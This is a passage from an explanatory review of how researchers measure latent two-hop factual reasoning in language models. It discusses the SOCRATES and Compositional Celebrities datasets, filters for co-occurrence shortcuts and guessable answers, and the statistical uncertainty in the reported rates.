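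On the simplest questions, such as which of two inventions came first, Qwen3-8B failed on 0%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12% and DeepHermes-3 on 47%. Post-training may explain these differences, as Yu and colleagues suggest, but two models that each know 88% of the facts may know different ones, and the paper counts a different number of questions for each model (17, 25 and 19). These questions also require comparing two facts rather than finding a bridge entity, so the percentages don't apply to two-hop questions.

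The strict check itself lowers the failure rate. When Yu and colleagues used only the check on sub-questions, the overall failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, depending on the model. Adding the paraphrase check removed 15–44% of the questions that had passed. They treat the drop in the failure rate as a correction for facts that the models didn't reliably know, but part of it may come from losing harder questions, as in the earlier example with five paraphrases.

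### What a shared set costs

A shared set can never be larger than the smallest set any one model contributes. In the comparison of A and B it has 300 questions, half as many as A's own set. It can shrink quickly as more models are added. If each model knew both facts for 60% of 1,000 questions, independently of the other models, two models would share 360 questions, five about 78, and ten about 6. Real models mostly learn the same famous facts, so their sets overlap much more, but including one weak model can still remove most of the questions.

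The remaining questions are also a biased sample, because even the weakest model gets their individual facts right. A comparative score is therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest models compose obscure facts. Adding a weak model to the comparison can change every other model's score.

Comparing two models at a time keeps more questions, but the results may not form a consistent ranking. Each pair is scored on a different set of shared questions, so A might beat B and B might beat a third model, D, while D beats A. It therefore makes sense to publish each model's own rate alongside the rate on shared questions, with both denominators.

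### How uncertain a small sample is

SOCRATES has a minimum denominator of 30 questions. If a model gets 25 of 30 right, its rate is 83%, but a sample this small leaves a lot of room for chance. A standard way to show the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ questions, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

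For 25 right out of 30 (83%), the interval runs from about 66% to 93%. For 20 right out of 30 (67%), it runs from about 49% to 81%, so the two intervals overlap considerably. With around 200 questions, the interval for a rate of 83% would shrink to about five points on either side.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a model got 30 out of 30, that formula gives an interval with no width, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval is 89% to 100%.

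The Wilson formula, applied to the results of Yu and colleagues, gives failure rate ranges of 0–18% for Qwen3 (0 of 17), 4–30% for Qwen2.5 (3 of 25) and 27–68% for DeepHermes (9 of 19). The difference between Qwen3 and DeepHermes is too large to attribute to sampling noise, though the different questions could explain some of it. It is much less certain that Qwen3 fails less often than Qwen2.5.

Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the interval formula assumes that the questions are independent. If ten of 30 questions go through the same country, a model that can't use its knowledge of that country may fail on all ten, so the sample carries less information than 30 independent questions would. A larger sample also doesn't correct a biased formula for the composition rate. In the running example, the interval around 120/540 is about 19% to 26%, which includes the 24% from the symmetric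 filter. With 100 times as many questions in the same proportions, the interval would be far narrower, but the rates would still be 22% and 24%.

### The gap across 18 kinds of task

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on 18 tasks, which cover a wider range than questions about celebrities. Each task applies one function and then another. Some are ordinary two-hop questions, such as book to author to birth year, or landmark to country to capital. Others involve finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, or rotating a colour's hue and naming the new colour. Each task has between 743 and 4,996 examples.

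Each prompt gives the model ten worked examples and a new input, without stating the task. The model has to infer from examples such as "Heartbreak Hotel" followed by "1935" that it should give the artist's birth year. Khandelwal and Pavlick test the single hops in the same format and accept only exact matches. If a task can also be done in another order, such as translating a word first and then finding its Spanish antonym, they also require the model to get those steps right, which makes $K$ smaller.

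For Llama 3 3B, the gap among known examples ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Across tasks, the share of examples with all hops right did not correlate with the share on which the model also got the composition right ($r^2 = 0.00$), so the model can often answer a task's separate hops correctly and still rarely compose them.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then tested more models on 100 examples from each of four tasks: the antonym translation, the add-and-double task, park to country to capital, and book to author to birth year.

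| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini, a reasoning model | 49% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 41% | 31% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement diminished with size, and the gap did not shrink between Llama 3 70B and the instruction-tuned 405B model. Each model has its own denominator, so the comparison could understate the improvement if the larger models also answered the individual hops of harder examples correctly. Only two of the four tasks are two-hop questions about stored facts, which is another reason not to compare these percentages directly with those from SOCRATES or Compositional Celebrities.

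The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, so their figures don't measure latent reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's 31% is surprisingly high for a model that can write out the intermediate step. Some of its errors may come from misjudging which task the examples show, or from running out of tokens. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a clear gap remained, but it shrank more steeply with model size and with reasoning, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. So at least part of the stronger models' original gap seems to come from the prompt format.

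A small gap doesn't prove that a model joins the facts either. Khandelwal and Pavlick removed landmarks and parks located in their country's capital, but they didn't filter out individual answers that a model could guess. They also applied the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at each layer into the words it most resembles, to Llama 3 3B. The English antonym usually showed up before the model gave a word's Spanish antonym, but the director's name generally didn't show up at all when the model gave the birth year of a film's director. The logit lens can miss information that a model stores in another form, so this doesn't prove that the model skipped the director. But if models learn direct links from works to birth years, those links, rather than better composition, could explain part of why the gap shrinks as models grow.

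## Head and answer entities that appear together in training text

If a model has learned a direct link from the head entity to the answer entity, it doesn't need the bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SOCRATES, illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year. The bridge entity is 1984, the year of Johansson's birth and of the Los Angeles Olympics, so the answer is "United States". But Johansson is American, and many texts mention both her and the United States. In training, a model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so after enough of these texts her name alone makes "United States" more likely, and the model can finish the sentence correctly without using her birth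 year.

The link in this example comes from a different fact, Johansson's nationality, and leads to the right answer by coincidence. For Emma Stone, an American actress born in 1988, the same kind of link would give the wrong answer, because South Korea hosted that year's Summer Olympics. Sometimes the link comes from the combined fact, as when an article about "Imagine" mentions Yoko Ono. This kind of link is harder to detect because it gives the right answer every time. Both are subject-object shortcuts, where the subject is the head entity and the object is the answer entity, and the single-hop check doesn't catch either of them.

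### From single facts to two-hop questions

Researchers first studied how entities appearing together in training text affect a model's predictions of single facts. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model picks a word because it often appears with the subject, whatever the sentence is about. Given "Barack Obama was born in", a model might choose Chicago because its training text often mentions Obama with Chicago.

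A correlation between word counts and answers can't show whether a model has learned facts or relies on which words appear together, because people write a lot about true facts, and a model that had learned them would also favour frequent pairs. Retraining a model on text with altered counts would show this but costs too much. Elazar and colleagues instead compared the object that appears most often alongside a subject with the second most frequent one, adjusting for how often each pair appears. For the web browser Safari, the training text had 269 sentences that also mentioned Apple and 256 that also mentioned Google. They tested sentences such as "Safari is a product of" and others that call for a different answer of the same kind, such as "Safari was sold to".

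In BERT-base, an early model that fills in blanks, an object's chance of being the model's answer rose by about 18.5 percentage points if it was the object that appeared most often with the subject in training text. It rose by only about 3 points if the model had seen the exact sentence in training. Some of the larger effect may come from knowledge, since the object that appears most often with the subject is often the correct answer. The method also assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the counts from the training text and the model's answers. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Cheongwoong Kang and Jaesik Choi as evidence that large language models can also favour a word that often appears with the subject over the correct answer.

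In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted how often the first and last entities in a chain of facts appeared together in Wikipedia and in a sample of Dolma, a public collection of training text. They used 3,000 questions of two, three and four hops from MQuAKE. In Wikipedia, more than two-thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once, and some did so over 10,000 times. For the question "What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO?", the count for "Twitter" and "United States of America" was 35,435.

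The highest counts may be unreliable. Ju and colleagues list 25,834 Wikipedia matches for the pair "Fanta" and "Atlanta", where the drink's maker is based. That seems far too many for a soft drink, and the search may have matched "Fanta" inside words such as "Fantasy".

Ju and colleagues tested whether models use such links by looking for the neurons that most influenced GPT-J's answers. The neurons for a multi-hop question overlapped slightly less with those for its single hops when the first and last entities appeared together more than ten times (2.89 against 3.41 on their overlap score). The difference is in the expected direction but small, and both scores are low.

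Ju and colleagues' results on editing are more convincing. If a model has linked the next Olympic Games directly to Asia, editing its stored host country from Japan to France won't make it answer "Europe". They attribute about 20% of failed multi-hop edits to shortcuts, and these failures tended to involve entity pairs that often appear together. When they erased the neurons associated with shortcuts for frequent pairs, these failures became much less common.

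### The SOCRATES filter

Yang and colleagues started with about 100,000 two-hop cases built from Wikidata. They had already avoided relations that tend to link the head and answer entities directly, such as a novel's main character followed by the character's creator. They also dropped cases where the country that hosted an event was the person's country of birth or citizenship, which excludes the Johansson question. They then searched training text for the remaining head-answer pairs.

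1. They collected every name that Wikidata lists for the head entity and for the answer entity. One of their examples asks who won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine in the year Lagos State University was founded. The university is also called "LASU", and the list for the winner, Barbara McClintock, includes "Eleanor McClintock", so there are four pairs of names to look for.
2. They searched for each pair in six public collections of training text: two versions of Dolma, plus Tulu v2, OSCAR, C4 and OpenWebText. The search ignored the difference between capital and small letters.
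3. They dropped the case if any pair of names appeared in the same document, even once.

If $E_1$ and $E_3$ are the sets of names for the head and answer entities, and $D$ is the set of documents, a case survives only if

$$\text{no } d \in D \text{ contains both some } a \in E_1 \text{ and some } b \in E_3.$$

About 32,000 cases, roughly a third, passed the filter. It also changed the mix of questions, since some composition types lost nearly all their cases and four of the 21 disappeared. Yang and colleagues then removed faulty cases and some of the many questions about years, which left 7,232 cases.

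They also required the two entities in each single hop (head and bridge, bridge and answer) to appear together in at least one Dolma document. This makes it more likely that a model had a chance to learn each fact, while the main filter removes text that could teach it the combined answer.

### Documents and public text as stand-ins

Ideally, the search would cover the exact sequences a model trained on, which are the stretches of text it processed at one time, but developers rarely publish how they divided their documents into sequences. If each sequence comes from a single document, two names that share a sequence also share a document, so searching by document is the stricter test. It can be needlessly strict, since two names at opposite ends of a long book may never appear in the same sequence.

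A finer search counts only the places where two names occur within a set number of tokens of each other. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) uses an index that does this to reward models for factually plausible sentences. Dataset builders could use such an index to keep pairs that appear only far apart, but they would have to choose a distance, and a model trained on long sequences can still learn links between distant names.

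A document search can also miss names that appear together in a training sequence but in different documents, because developers usually pack several documents into one sequence to save computation. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, trained models further on Wikipedia articles, with related articles packed together. With six articles per sequence, Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered 79% of questions from the dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 62% with one article per sequence. The gain depended on letting the model use words from one article when predicting words in the next.

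This probably matters less for SOCRATES than one would expect from the numbers. Prato and colleagues deliberately packed together articles relevant to the same question, and their models wrote out the articles they recalled before answering. With random packing, a given head and answer entity would rarely appear in the same sequence, and some developers prevent models from using text from other documents in the sequence.

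Most developers of commercial models don't release their training data, so Yang and colleagues assume that a pair missing from a large enough share of the public web is probably missing from the private data too. Their six collections contain about 4.8 billion unique documents, but 4.4 billion of these come from one version of Dolma. The collections overlap, so they provide much less independent evidence than six collections with no shared documents would. They also can't show what a developer has added from licensed books or private databases.

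In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) use a filter that needs less computation and doesn't search text. They build chains from Wikidata and drop any chain in which Wikidata directly links two non-neighbouring entities, or in which one entity's name contains the name of a later one. Their example of a two-hop question is "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" Wikidata may have no direct link between *Jaws* and 1946, the year Steven Spielberg was born, but plenty of articles could mention both.

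The three main models in *ImplicitHop* answered 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory when they knew both facts. On SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues measured 7.6% for GPT-4o and 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *ImplicitHop*'s weaker filter could explain part of the difference, but its models are also newer and its questions are different. A fair comparison would need to test the same models on both datasets.

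### Compositional Celebrities under the same search

Ofir Press and colleagues tried to build Compositional Celebrities from combinations of facts that were unlikely to appear in training text, but they didn't search any text to confirm this. Yang and colleagues searched one version of Dolma and found that the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document for 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85.3%), leaving 1,278 without a match.

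| What the question asks about the celebrity's birth | Questions | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the birth country | 468 | 100% |
| Rounded latitude of the birth country | 468 | 100% |
| US president in the birth year | 708 | 98.4% |
| Calling code of the birth country | 468 | 97.4% |
| Nobel laureate in literature in the birth year | 708 | 87.6% |
| Winner of the Masters golf tournament in the birth year | 725 | 81.2% |
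| Currency symbol of the birth country | 468 | 76.3% |
| Estonian name of the birth country | 468 | 64.3% |
| Urdu name of the birth country | 468 | 20.5% |

Some of these matches mean little because the answer is just a number. A country's rounded latitude might be 38, for example, and almost any long article about a celebrity contains numbers. Questions about longitude, calling codes and numerical country codes have the same problem. Without these four categories, the share is still 82% (5,582 of 6,821), so they don't explain the overall result.

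The figure for Urdu may be too low. Dolma is mostly English text, so a model trained on more Urdu could have seen many of the pairs that the search missed. Yang and colleagues also point out that they searched only one collection and not for every alias, so the true share could be higher than 85%.

The audit shows how many questions could have a shortcut, but not how many answers came from one. Yang and colleagues also built a dataset with almost the same mix of question types as SOCRATES but without the filters, and scored it without removing guesses. Average latent composability was about three times as high on this dataset as on SOCRATES. They changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the corpus search.

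### Checking against the web and a full training set

The best models answered over 80% of the SOCRATES questions with a country as the bridge entity, so the corpus search may have missed some pairs of head and answer entities that appear together. Yang and colleagues therefore searched for the pairs on Google, which they say covers about 400 billion documents, and removed any question whose pair appeared together.

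Only five models still had at least 30 usable questions. Their relative drop in latent composability, $(c - c')/c$, averaged 0.03, where $c$ is a model's score before this step and $c'$ is its score afterwards. A drop of that size would take a score of 80% to about 78%. If the high scores had depended on pairs that the first search missed, the drop should have been much larger.

The scores in this check are imprecise, however, because SOCRATES has only 166 questions with a country as the bridge entity. Averaging over five models can also hide a rise in one and a fall in another. The result is good evidence against a large hidden effect, but it can't exclude a moderate one.

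OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a more direct test because its developers released the training sequences in order, along with 557 copies of the model saved during training. Yang and colleagues searched every sequence and kept only questions whose head and answer entities never appeared together in a sequence. They also required the model to answer both single hops correctly at some point in training, and removed questions that it could have guessed at any point, which left 110 questions.

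OLMo answered 13 of these (12%) correctly at some point. For 12 of the 13, it first gave the right two-hop answer only after it had learned both facts, as one would expect if it had combined them. Its success on at least these questions can't come from a sequence that names both the head and the answer entity, unless the text used a name that the search didn't cover.

The order of learning is weaker evidence than it looks. If OLMo had learned both facts in the first fifth of training, a lucky answer at a random point in training would still come after them four times out of five. A question also counts as a success if the model answers it correctly in only one of the 557 copies, so the model has many chances to get it right by luck. It would help to know how often the model kept answering correctly after its first correct answer. Yang and colleagues treat the 13 cases as examples, not as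 an estimate of a rate, which seems right.

### Linked entities and real composition

A model may combine two facts even when a direct link is available. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built an attribution graph, which maps how features inside the model influence each other and the answer. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

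In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues report that this two-step reasoning exists alongside shortcut reasoning, so the model's answer draws on both.

They then changed the features inside the model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If the direct link from Dallas to Austin had been the main cause of the answer, replacing the Texas features should have had little effect.

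SOCRATES would exclude this question because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin. The filter therefore removes some questions that a model does answer by composing facts, and the score covers only questions about entities that rarely or never appear together. If models are better at combining facts about well-documented entities, the score will understate how often they compose facts on ordinary questions.

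The finding also makes it harder to separate correct answers reached by composition from those reached by shortcuts. If both routes contribute to an answer, either might be enough alone, or the model might need both. Swapping the bridge entity, as Lindsey and colleagues did, could help determine which is true for individual questions. But their method relies on a simplified replacement for parts of the model. It also gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are ones where it worked, so it can be used to show that two-step reasoning happens but not yet how often.

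### Links that a text search misses

A model can also reach the answer indirectly. One of Yang and colleagues' examples asks for the national anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is based. The bridge entity is Cambodia and the answer is "Nokor Reach". If some documents mention the university with Phnom Penh, the capital, and others mention Phnom Penh with the anthem, a model could follow these associations without identifying the country. It would still be joining two pieces of information, but not the two the question describes. Ju and colleagues count this as a departure from the correct reasoning because changing the bridge entity would not change the answer.

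The same example shows how a search can miss a name. The list for the anthem contains only "Nokor Reach", but English writers also spell it "Nokoreach", and Cambodian writers use Khmer script. The search would miss a document that names the university and uses only one of these other forms. Alias lists are likely to be least complete for obscure entities, which are also the most likely to remain after the search.

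Synthetic training data is potentially a bigger problem. A developer could automatically join facts from a knowledge graph such as Wikidata and train a model on sentences that state the combined answers. These sentences might not be on the web, so searching Google or a public corpus would not find them. Yang and colleagues consider this unlikely for the models they tested, because a model trained on many such sentences should have scored higher on SOCRATES. That argument is reasonable for the questions about years, where even the best models scored around 6%, but weaker for the questions about countries, where the scores were high.

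Karmim and colleagues showed that training text in which the head and answer entities appear together can have a large effect on two-hop accuracy. They added two-hop statements about some of their invented people to the training text, either as ordinary sentences or as subject-relation-object entries from a knowledge graph. They then trained the models on questions about three-quarters of these people and tested them on questions about the rest. GPT-2 answered 54% of the two-hop questions correctly when the added sentences left out the bridge entity, 71% when the graph entries left it out, and 76% with the best mixture of formats. The added statements did not help the models answer questions about people who appeared in none of them.

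Statements that included the bridge entity had almost no effect unless the training text also contained statements without it. Alone, they left two-hop accuracy at 2%. A text can therefore connect a head entity to an answer without teaching the model to answer the two-hop question. This is another reason not to treat every match in a corpus as a usable shortcut.

### Tracing two-hop answers to training text

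Researchers who train a model from scratch know all of its training data, so they can test directly whether it can answer two-hop questions whose combined answers were not in that data. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) points out that a model which memorises combined answers in a lookup table can answer only questions that appeared in training. Correct answers to new combinations therefore rule out pure memorisation.

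Zhang and colleagues studied a small model trained on abstract symbols. The model first memorised the two-hop facts in its training data. After much longer training, it also reached perfect accuracy on withheld two-hop facts whose component facts had both appeared in other two-hop examples. A model therefore doesn't always need to see a two-hop fact stated in training to answer correctly.

Other features of the training text still affect two-hop accuracy. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested questions whose bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, answered almost none of them. A modified network passes the bridge entity to a second round of processing as if it were an ordinary word. Two versions of this network answered nearly all the questions when trained to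 predict only the answer. When trained to predict every word, as language models are, the modified network improved and then got worse, although it still recalled both facts.

*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) found a more gradual effect with questions about chains of relationships between people. The researchers kept every individual fact in the training text but withheld some of them from the multi-hop examples. The model's best accuracy on questions that needed the withheld facts fell as more facts were withheld.

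These results suggest that searching the training text for the head and answer entities gives dataset builders only part of the information they need. Two questions can both pass the SOCRATES filter even if one's bridge entity often appears in two-hop statements in the training text and the other's never does. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may see facts about countries in combination more often than facts about years, which could explain why models do so much better on questions whose bridge entity is a country. They haven't tested this, but someone could count the two-hop statements for each bridge entity in OLMo's public training data and compare the counts with OLMo's answers.

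## Answers guessed from only part of the question

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without having seen the head and answer entities together, because it may be able to guess from part of the question. It may guess from the relations alone. For example, a model asked who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in a certain year may answer "Albert Einstein" because people write about him more than about other winners. It may also guess from the head entity's name. A model that has never learned where the University of Washington is can guess that it's in Washington, and then it needs only the second fact. A search of training text can miss both kinds of guess, so dataset builders also test what a model answers when part of the question is missing, and they remove questions in which a name makes a fact too easy to guess.

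### Guesses from the relation

Models were known to guess single facts from partial questions before anyone filtered two-hop questions for such guesses. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) compared the predictions of fill-in-the-blank models with and without the subject of the sentence. The correlation between the two sets of predictions exceeded 0.6 for more than half of the relations. The paper calls this "guided guessing", because the wording of the sentence largely determines which answers are likely and the subject only moderately influences the choice.

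A two-hop example is the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year John Glenn was born?" Glenn, an American astronaut, was born in 1921, and Einstein won that year's prize. A model that answers "Albert Einstein" to any question containing "Nobel Prize in Physics" will get this right. It will also pass the second-hop check, which asks directly about 1921. If it also gives Glenn's birth year correctly, the question counts as a successful composition.

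Leaving the year out of the question can expose the guess. If the model still answers "Albert Einstein", its answer for 1921 is poor evidence that it worked out the year.

Such guesses are rarely correct, but they can still affect results. In a set of 2,000 questions about the Nobel Prize in Physics, spread evenly over 100 years, always answering "Einstein" would score 1%. The best models scored around 6% on the SOCRATES questions with a year as the bridge entity, so one percentage point from guessing would be a noticeable part of the score.

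### Ablated questions

An ablated question is a question with a part removed. Biran et al. and SOCRATES each use two, but remove different parts. The table applies both methods to the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

| Part removed | What remains | Who uses it | Guess it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head entity | "The spouse of the performer is" | Biran and colleagues, SOCRATES | The two relations suggest a popular answer |
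| First relation | "The spouse of Imagine is" | Biran and colleagues | The model links "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono |
| Whole description of the bridge entity | "The spouse is" | SOCRATES | The second relation alone suggests a popular answer |

Biran and colleagues run their two prompts on each model separately and delete a query if the model answers either one correctly. This leaves between 70,334 (Llama 3 70B) and 74,056 (Pythia 12B) of the 82,020 queries, so the filter removes 10–14% of the dataset.

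Guessable queries could make up a far larger share of the models' right answers than of the whole dataset, because the models get most of the remaining queries wrong. Pythia 12B gave the right answer to at least one ablated prompt for 7,964 queries. After the filter removed such queries, the sample of cases where it got both the full query and its first hop right had only 172 cases. Biran and colleagues took at most 100 cases for each type of bridge entity, so at most one type can have reached that limit, and the sample includes every case of the other types. Unless that one type had thousands of correct cases, guessable queries probably made up most of this model's successes.

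Yang and colleagues say that earlier work overlooked shortcuts between the head and answer entities. This isn't quite fair to Biran and colleagues, whose second prompt is explicitly meant to catch a model that answers correctly because the two are strongly correlated. Because that prompt tests behaviour, it can be used on models whose training data isn't public. Neither of the SOCRATES prompts includes the head entity, so they can't detect such a link, and SOCRATES relies on its corpus search for that.

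The behavioural test can also keep or delete the wrong queries. A song can't have a spouse, so "The spouse of Imagine is" is an odd prompt. A model that has linked the song to Yoko Ono might still continue it with something vague, and the filter would keep the query. Or the model might take the prompt to mean the song's performer, identify Lennon and then recall his wife. The filter would then delete the query even though the model had combined the two facts.

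Testing a model with the head entity removed can also fail to catch guesses. Biran and colleagues use greedy decoding, so they see only the model's first choice. Suppose a model is asked for the nationality of an unnamed singer, who is American, and gives "British" a probability of 35% and "American" 30%. When the question includes the song's title, "American" rises to 40% and becomes the first choice. The query passes the filter because the model answered wrongly without the title, although the title raised the probability of the right answer by only 10 percentage points. This is the guided guessing described in the 2021 paper. Comparing the probability of the right answer with and without the head entity would detect it.

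### Limiting guesses when choosing the questions

Before testing any model, dataset builders can also make guessing less likely to succeed. When Zhang and colleagues built a set of two-hop questions from real-world facts, they capped each answer at 20% of the questions with a given pair of relations. They also dropped any pair of relations with fewer than ten different answers.

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* sets a stricter limit. Greenblatt chose question templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. The same limit applies to intermediate values, because if most of the people in the questions had died at the same age, a model could guess that age and name the right chemical element without knowing anything about the person.

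A limit of this kind puts a rough bound on how much guessing can help. Let $p$ be the share of questions on which a model composes the facts, and $c$ the share on which the most common answer is right. If the model gives the most common answer whenever it fails to compose, and composes equally often whatever the answer is, its accuracy $a$ is

$$a = p + (1 - p)c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}.$$

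If the limit is 20%, a model with 30% accuracy might be composing facts on only 12.5% of the questions. If it is 5%, the figure is about 26%. Applying the formula with the 5% limit to Greenblatt's results lowers Gemini 3 Pro's figure from 60% to 58% and GPT-4's from 9.7% to 4.9%, so guesses could account for about half of GPT-4's right answers.

Balancing the answers doesn't identify which answers are guesses, so it can't replace ablated questions. The limit it sets on accuracy from guessing also holds only if the model makes the same guess every time. A model that adjusts its guess to the head entity, for instance by answering "Italy" for a singer with an Italian-sounding name, can score well above that limit.

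### Names that give away the bridge entity

The idea of filtering out revealing names comes from Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*. BERT had done well on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, and some researchers took this as evidence that it had memorised many facts. Poerner and colleagues suspected that BERT was partly guessing the answers from the names. It correctly gave French as the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Kurdish for Kad Merad, who are also French actors.

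They applied two filters to LAMA:

1. The first deletes a fact if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". For some relations this removes a large share of the facts, and for manufacturers it removes 81%.
2. The second deals with people's names. It splits a name into its parts and asks BERT which language each part is common in. If the right answer is among BERT's top three for either part, the filter deletes the fact.

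BERT's average accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points on the remaining facts. Some of this drop may come from removing facts that BERT had learned, since a model can have learned both that "Jean" is a French name and that Jean Marais spoke French.

In a two-hop question, the head entity's name can reveal the bridge entity, and the other checks tend to miss this. For example, "What is the capital of the state where the University of Washington is located?" (Olympia) contains the bridge entity, Washington, so the model is effectively answering "What is the capital of Washington?" It passes the single-hop check on the university's location by reading the name. If testers remove the head entity, they also remove the clue, so the model fails the ablated question and the two-hop question appears to have no shortcut.

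Yang and colleagues use a separate filter for name cues, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku as guessers, to find questions in which the head entity's name gives away the bridge entity. A language model can catch clues that string matching would miss. For example, "Universidade Federal" in a university's name suggests Brazil, even though the name doesn't include the word "Brazil".

A language model used as a guesser may have learned the fact in training. If it correctly places a university in Brazil, it could have used the language of the name or what it had learned about the university. Because the filter can't distinguish the two, it would remove some well-known entities whose names reveal nothing. The filter also uses the same two guessers for every model under test, so any clue that both miss stays available to a stronger model.

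Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, avoid the first problem by using invented people. A model can't remember where an invented person was born, so a confident answer has to come from the name or the wording. They asked about each person in several paraphrases and counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five of the paraphrases. GPT-2 XL gave confident answers of a suitable kind, each with one identifiable bias behind it, for 1,868 invented facts, and Llama 2 13B did so for 2,062. Saynova and colleagues were collecting clear examples, not trying to classify every answer, so these counts aren't rates. But they confirm that a model can repeat a guess based on a name across many wordings.

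Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 real facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which earlier studies had used to locate where the model stores its knowledge. They judged that the model likely relied on such clues for 510 of them (42%). GPT-2 XL is a small, old model, and a newer one has probably stored more of these facts, but a model that has stored a fact can still use the clue.

A name can also suggest the wrong answer. Washington University is in St. Louis, Missouri, and Miami University is in Ohio. Questions about such places are useful because a model that guesses from the name gets them wrong, so a right answer is good evidence that the model knows the first fact. But a dataset of only misleading names would have the opposite bias, because it would penalise models for guessing from names, which usually works.

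### Accidental matches

Sometimes the head entity is connected to the right answer through a fact the question doesn't ask about, as in the question about Scarlett Johansson and the 1984 Summer Olympics.

SOCRATES has rules against such accidental matches, including one that drops a question if the host country is the person's country of birth or citizenship.

The SOCRATES rules use Wikidata, so they don't depend on what a corpus search finds. A limit on common answers would still let a guess based on nationality succeed some of the time, whereas SOCRATES removes every question that such a guess would answer correctly. This makes right answers more convincing, but a model with a mild tendency to answer with a person's nationality will score lower on this set than on randomly chosen questions. The filtered score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model answers ordinary questions correctly.

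The rules cover only the connections the builders thought of. A person might have moved to the host country, or won a medal there, and a model could use that connection instead. The corpus search should catch many of these cases, since a text about the medal would probably mention both the person and the country.

### Guessable questions that a model still composes

A right answer to an ablated question doesn't show that the model guessed when it saw the full question. A model that knows Glenn's birth year and every physics laureate might well name Einstein when the question leaves out the year, because it has to give some answer. Given the full question, it might still work out that the year is 1921 and use that to identify Einstein. SOCRATES discards this success, and how much this lowers the score depends on the denominator.

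Researchers have argued about whether the same conclusion holds in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies or contradicts another (the hypothesis). Models trained on the hypothesis alone did surprisingly well, which led some researchers to conclude that models trained on both sentences were ignoring the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples that a weaker model could label correctly, in most cases from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the rest of the text so that the correct label changed. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label.

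Their full-input model, RoBERTa, mostly gave the new answer. Across the 600 rewritten examples, it was right 75–90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% for the eighth. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that success on part of the input is a warning sign that a model may be guessing, not proof that it is. The parallel with two-hop questions isn't exact, because they trained separate models for the full and partial inputs, while the tests in SOCRATES and by Biran and colleagues give both versions to the same model. That makes the two-hop tests somewhat more informative about the model in question, but they still show only that it could have guessed, not that it did.

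Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, object even to giving the same model a shortened input. A question with a part missing is unlike the model's usual input, so the answer may reflect how the model handles odd inputs. Instead of deleting the part, they replace it with the corresponding part of another example and check whether the prediction changes, using five random replacements for each example.

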